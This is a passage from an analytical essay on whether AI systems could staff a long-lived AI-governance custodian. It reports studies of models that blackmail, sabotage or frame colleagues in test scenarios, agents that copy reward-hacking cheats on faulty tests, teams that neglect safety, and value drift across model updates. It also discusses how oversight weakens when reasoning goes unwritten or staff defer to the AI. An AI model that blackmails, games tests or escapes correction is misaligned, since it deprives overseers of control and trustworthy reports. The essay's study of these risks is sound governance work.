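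Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI, including a hypothetical agency modelled on the IAEA. One criterion is non-domination, a term from political theory meaning that people subject to a power can in practice challenge, review and override its decisions. Non-domination and public legitimacy were under strain more consistently than the ability to correct mistakes or survive shocks. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, and Rost offers the pattern only as a hypothesis.

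Long terms, guaranteed money and secrecy protect a custodian's mission, but they would also shield a custodian that abused its power. Founders could reduce this danger by limiting the custodian to verification. It would own no advanced AI, keep what it learned for only a fixed period before deleting it, and leave penalties to a separate body whose decisions companies and states could appeal.

A custodian that has to wait for another body's approval may act too late, since a dangerous model can be copied in hours. One compromise would let the custodian order a halt of up to 30 days, which would lapse unless the other body confirmed it. The custodian could still ruin a company by ordering one halt after another, so it should need the other body's consent to repeat one.

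## Could AI systems keep the mission for us?

Many failures of guardian institutions begin with their staff, who retire, hope for jobs in the industry they oversee or gradually adopt its outlook. An institution staffed by AI systems might avoid some of these problems, and three researchers have argued that it could keep its purpose far longer than any human institution.

### The argument for lock-in

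Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 paper, now online as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years. By AGI, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

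The first premise of the argument for using AI systems is that people could store a goal without losing any of it. A treaty preserves its drafters' words, but after they die nobody can ask them how it applies to a new technology. An AI system could question the founders about hundreds of difficult cases while they were alive, and later judge new cases as they would have. Copying would protect the stored system from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1-in-1,000 chance of corruption, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and the premise also assumes that the founders knew what they wanted.

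The second premise is that the staff would share the institution's goal. AI staff would not age or retire, and the institution could copy its best inspector instead of spending ten years training another. But ensuring that they share the goal requires solving the alignment problem, which Finnveden and colleagues concede nobody has done. They think a powerful institution could get by with solving an easier version of the problem, because it could use systems no smarter than people, study them at length and ban less careful competitors.

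Third, the staff's values must stay stable as the AI systems learn about a changing world, because what they learn might change those values. The paper proposes resetting the systems often to a tested state and having those that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. For hard disputes, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original system and give each one the evidence in a different order. If the order changed the verdict, the institution would know that the verdict was unreliable.

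Finally, the paper assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, so nobody outside can stop it. No proposal for an AI custodian would give it that dominance. Iran could have shut out perfectly faithful AI inspectors as easily as human ones. The argument therefore applies better to a world government than to a treaty inspectorate.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storage and dominance, and less sure about alignment and drift. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, so ending ageing may not by itself make a regime last. Holden Karnofsky had used the idea of lock-in to argue that this century could be the most important ever, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called the idea one of the weakest points in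 his case.

### Does training carry over to new situations?

A custodian would face cases that its founders never imagined, so its AI staff would need to generalize well beyond the examples in their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Anthropic models. In fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 percent of the time.

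Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced this rate only to 15 percent. When the answers in the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A different set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text and also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. Benefits of this kind lasted through a further round of training.

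These results only partly support the second premise. A custodian could not accept an AI that resorted to blackmail in 19 percent of tests, and a lower score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. An institution that judged its AI staff by such a test would be measuring how well their training had prepared them for it.

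In December, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less encouraging. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over much better than others. But founders would need to know beforehand which method would hold up in a situation they could not describe. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Oversight of recent models is also getting harder, because they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

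### When AI staff work together

An office of AI officials might behave badly even if each one behaved well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Under the rules, they could not tailor code to pass that test and had to explain if they could not complete the task.

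When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after a shared record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent.

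One result supports resetting AI staff. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70 percent of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not. A fresh agent that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39 percent. But an institution that kept resetting its staff would lose what they had learned. If it kept a full record of past decisions instead, one bad precedent could mislead everyone who read it.

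Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Results also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Teams can also neglect safety when nobody cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch 95 percent of cases, but the budget was too small for that, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

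With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between the team and the single agent was only 3 points with the same model, the smallest of the five. Founders could not have predicted either result by testing one agent.

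Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the team's sepsis score by about 26 points on average across the models. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, more than the 24 points by which the single agent had outscored the team.

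Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and having a safety lead alone gave inconsistent results. But the finding matters for the lock-in argument, which relies on a quick inference from faithful staff to a faithful institution. Every member of the team had the same training, and the team still needed the kind of rule a human organization would use.

Checking each system for drift may not be enough either. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers gave simulated people particular values and let them talk. Only 1.9 percent of those run on the model GPT-4o drifted, even by a strict measure, but repeated conversations could still distort the society's overall mix of values.

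### New ways to fail

A human institution that loses 5 percent of its staff a year has many veterans to teach the newcomers. An AI custodian could replace its whole workforce in a day by installing a new model, leaving no veterans to teach the new one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values shifted across successive models in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The developers of those models were presumably not trying to keep the values fixed, and a custodian that tried might do better.

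Suppose a custodian replaces its AI model every two years, and each replacement has a 1 percent chance of subtly altering how the mission is understood. Over a century, the chance of at least one such alteration is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Reducing this to 1 percent would require a risk per replacement of about 1 in 5,000, and it would be hard to show that a new model met that standard.

The custodian could keep its old model, but the companies it inspected would soon have better models that might outwit the old one. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could solve this by banning superior AI or halting technical progress. A custodian whose settlement allowed progress would have to keep upgrading its model.

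Copies of a model also share its faults. If nine independent reviewers each misjudge 10 percent of cases, a majority of them will be wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000. But if the reviewers are copies of one model and all misjudge the same cases, the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time, and adding more copies won't help. The IAEA's human inspectors shared a mistaken assumption too, but a new lawyer from outside could still be surprised by it. A custodian could get some of this benefit by using models from several developers, although models that learned from similar text may share blind spots.

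Whoever controls an AI custodian's updates would control the custodian. The US president has needed dismissals, appointments and public orders to redirect the NRC, and reporters and senators could follow most of it. Someone with access to an AI custodian could change the equivalent of every official at once, perhaps without outsiders noticing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) recorded a change in one model's behaviour while its listed name stayed the same, and could not identify the cause. Checking only the last stage of training might not reveal a change in values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles they had been trained on beforehand.

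The obvious suppliers of the best models are also the companies the custodian would oversee. Founders could require several governments to approve each update and run the same secret test cases before and after it. They would also want staff with access to the whole training process and the expertise to understand it.

Those staff may become hard to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems look for ways to correct ten known faults in models, such as deception. The AI systems' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and the systems did no better when they started from the humans' ideas. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests could measure, partly because people with flawed judgment could miss an AI's errors on tasks without such tests.

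A custodian would have many tasks of that second kind. If AI systems did all the inspections, recruits would never get the practice they need to develop sound judgment. As the people who had inspected without AI left, their successors might approve the AI's findings because they had no way to dispute them.

### Preserving a mistake

Even if all these problems were solved, keeping the mission perfectly constant would preserve the founders' errors along with their purpose. Finnveden and colleagues warn that stable institutions with badly chosen and inflexible values could threaten humanity's whole future. They suggest making an institution resist all change except from sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

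The history of the IAEA shows why knowing the founders' intent might not be enough. Suppose someone in 1990 had asked a preserved system whether inspectors should look for secret plants in Iraq. By Rometsch's account, the negotiators of the model agreement had ruled this out, so a system that followed their intent might have defended the practice that failed. An AI settlement would raise such questions sooner, because limits on computing power go out of date quickly.

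Allowing the mission to be amended would help, but it would also give governments and companies a way to weaken it. The founders would face the same choice as with human staff, between a guardian that others can redirect and one that nobody can correct. A guardian that nobody can correct could last far longer if it were an AI. In a human institution, even the worst rules last only if each generation is willing to enforce them, and some officials refuse or resign.

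This is a strong reason not to give AI systems the final decision on what the mission means. They could instead explain publicly how a proposed amendment departs from the original agreement. Member states could then vote on it after a delay, with a large majority needed to pass it. That would make it harder to change the mission without anyone noticing, which is how the IAEA's work narrowed before 1991.

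### Memory, auditor or custodian

AI systems could help a custodian without taking it over. A system could serve as institutional memory by finding the reasons for an old rule, interviewing experts before they retire and letting newcomers ask about past cases. It could not supply what nobody had recorded or noticed, such as the unrecognized step in making Fogbank. Its answers should cite the original documents so that staff can check them. It should also label past decisions that later proved wrong, though Vaid's results suggest that AI staff might copy some of them anyway. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the decision to accept a cheat reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

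An AI auditor could read every page that companies submitted, which might stop them from overwhelming a regulator with paper, and could notice trends too slow for a weekly check to catch. Supervisors could measure its performance by planting known faults in the files and counting how many it missed. If it came from a different developer than the systems it checked, it would be less likely to share their flaws. The main danger is that human inspectors would become less careful because they thought the AI had already checked the files.

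Under full custody, AI systems would make findings, order halts and choose their own successors. This would be useful mainly where human decisions were too slow. But it relies on nearly every premise of the lock-in argument, and a mistake would be hard to reverse if the people who noticed it no longer had authority over the system. Letting an AI order only temporary halts, subject to human confirmation, would provide most of the speed at much less risk.

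Even the limited uses need people who can tell when the AI is wrong. A custodian could keep some of that skill by assigning a random tenth of its inspections to staff working without AI, then comparing their findings with the system's. This would be slower, and managers trying to save money would be tempted to drop it, much as the NNSA let work at its Fogbank pilot plant lapse.
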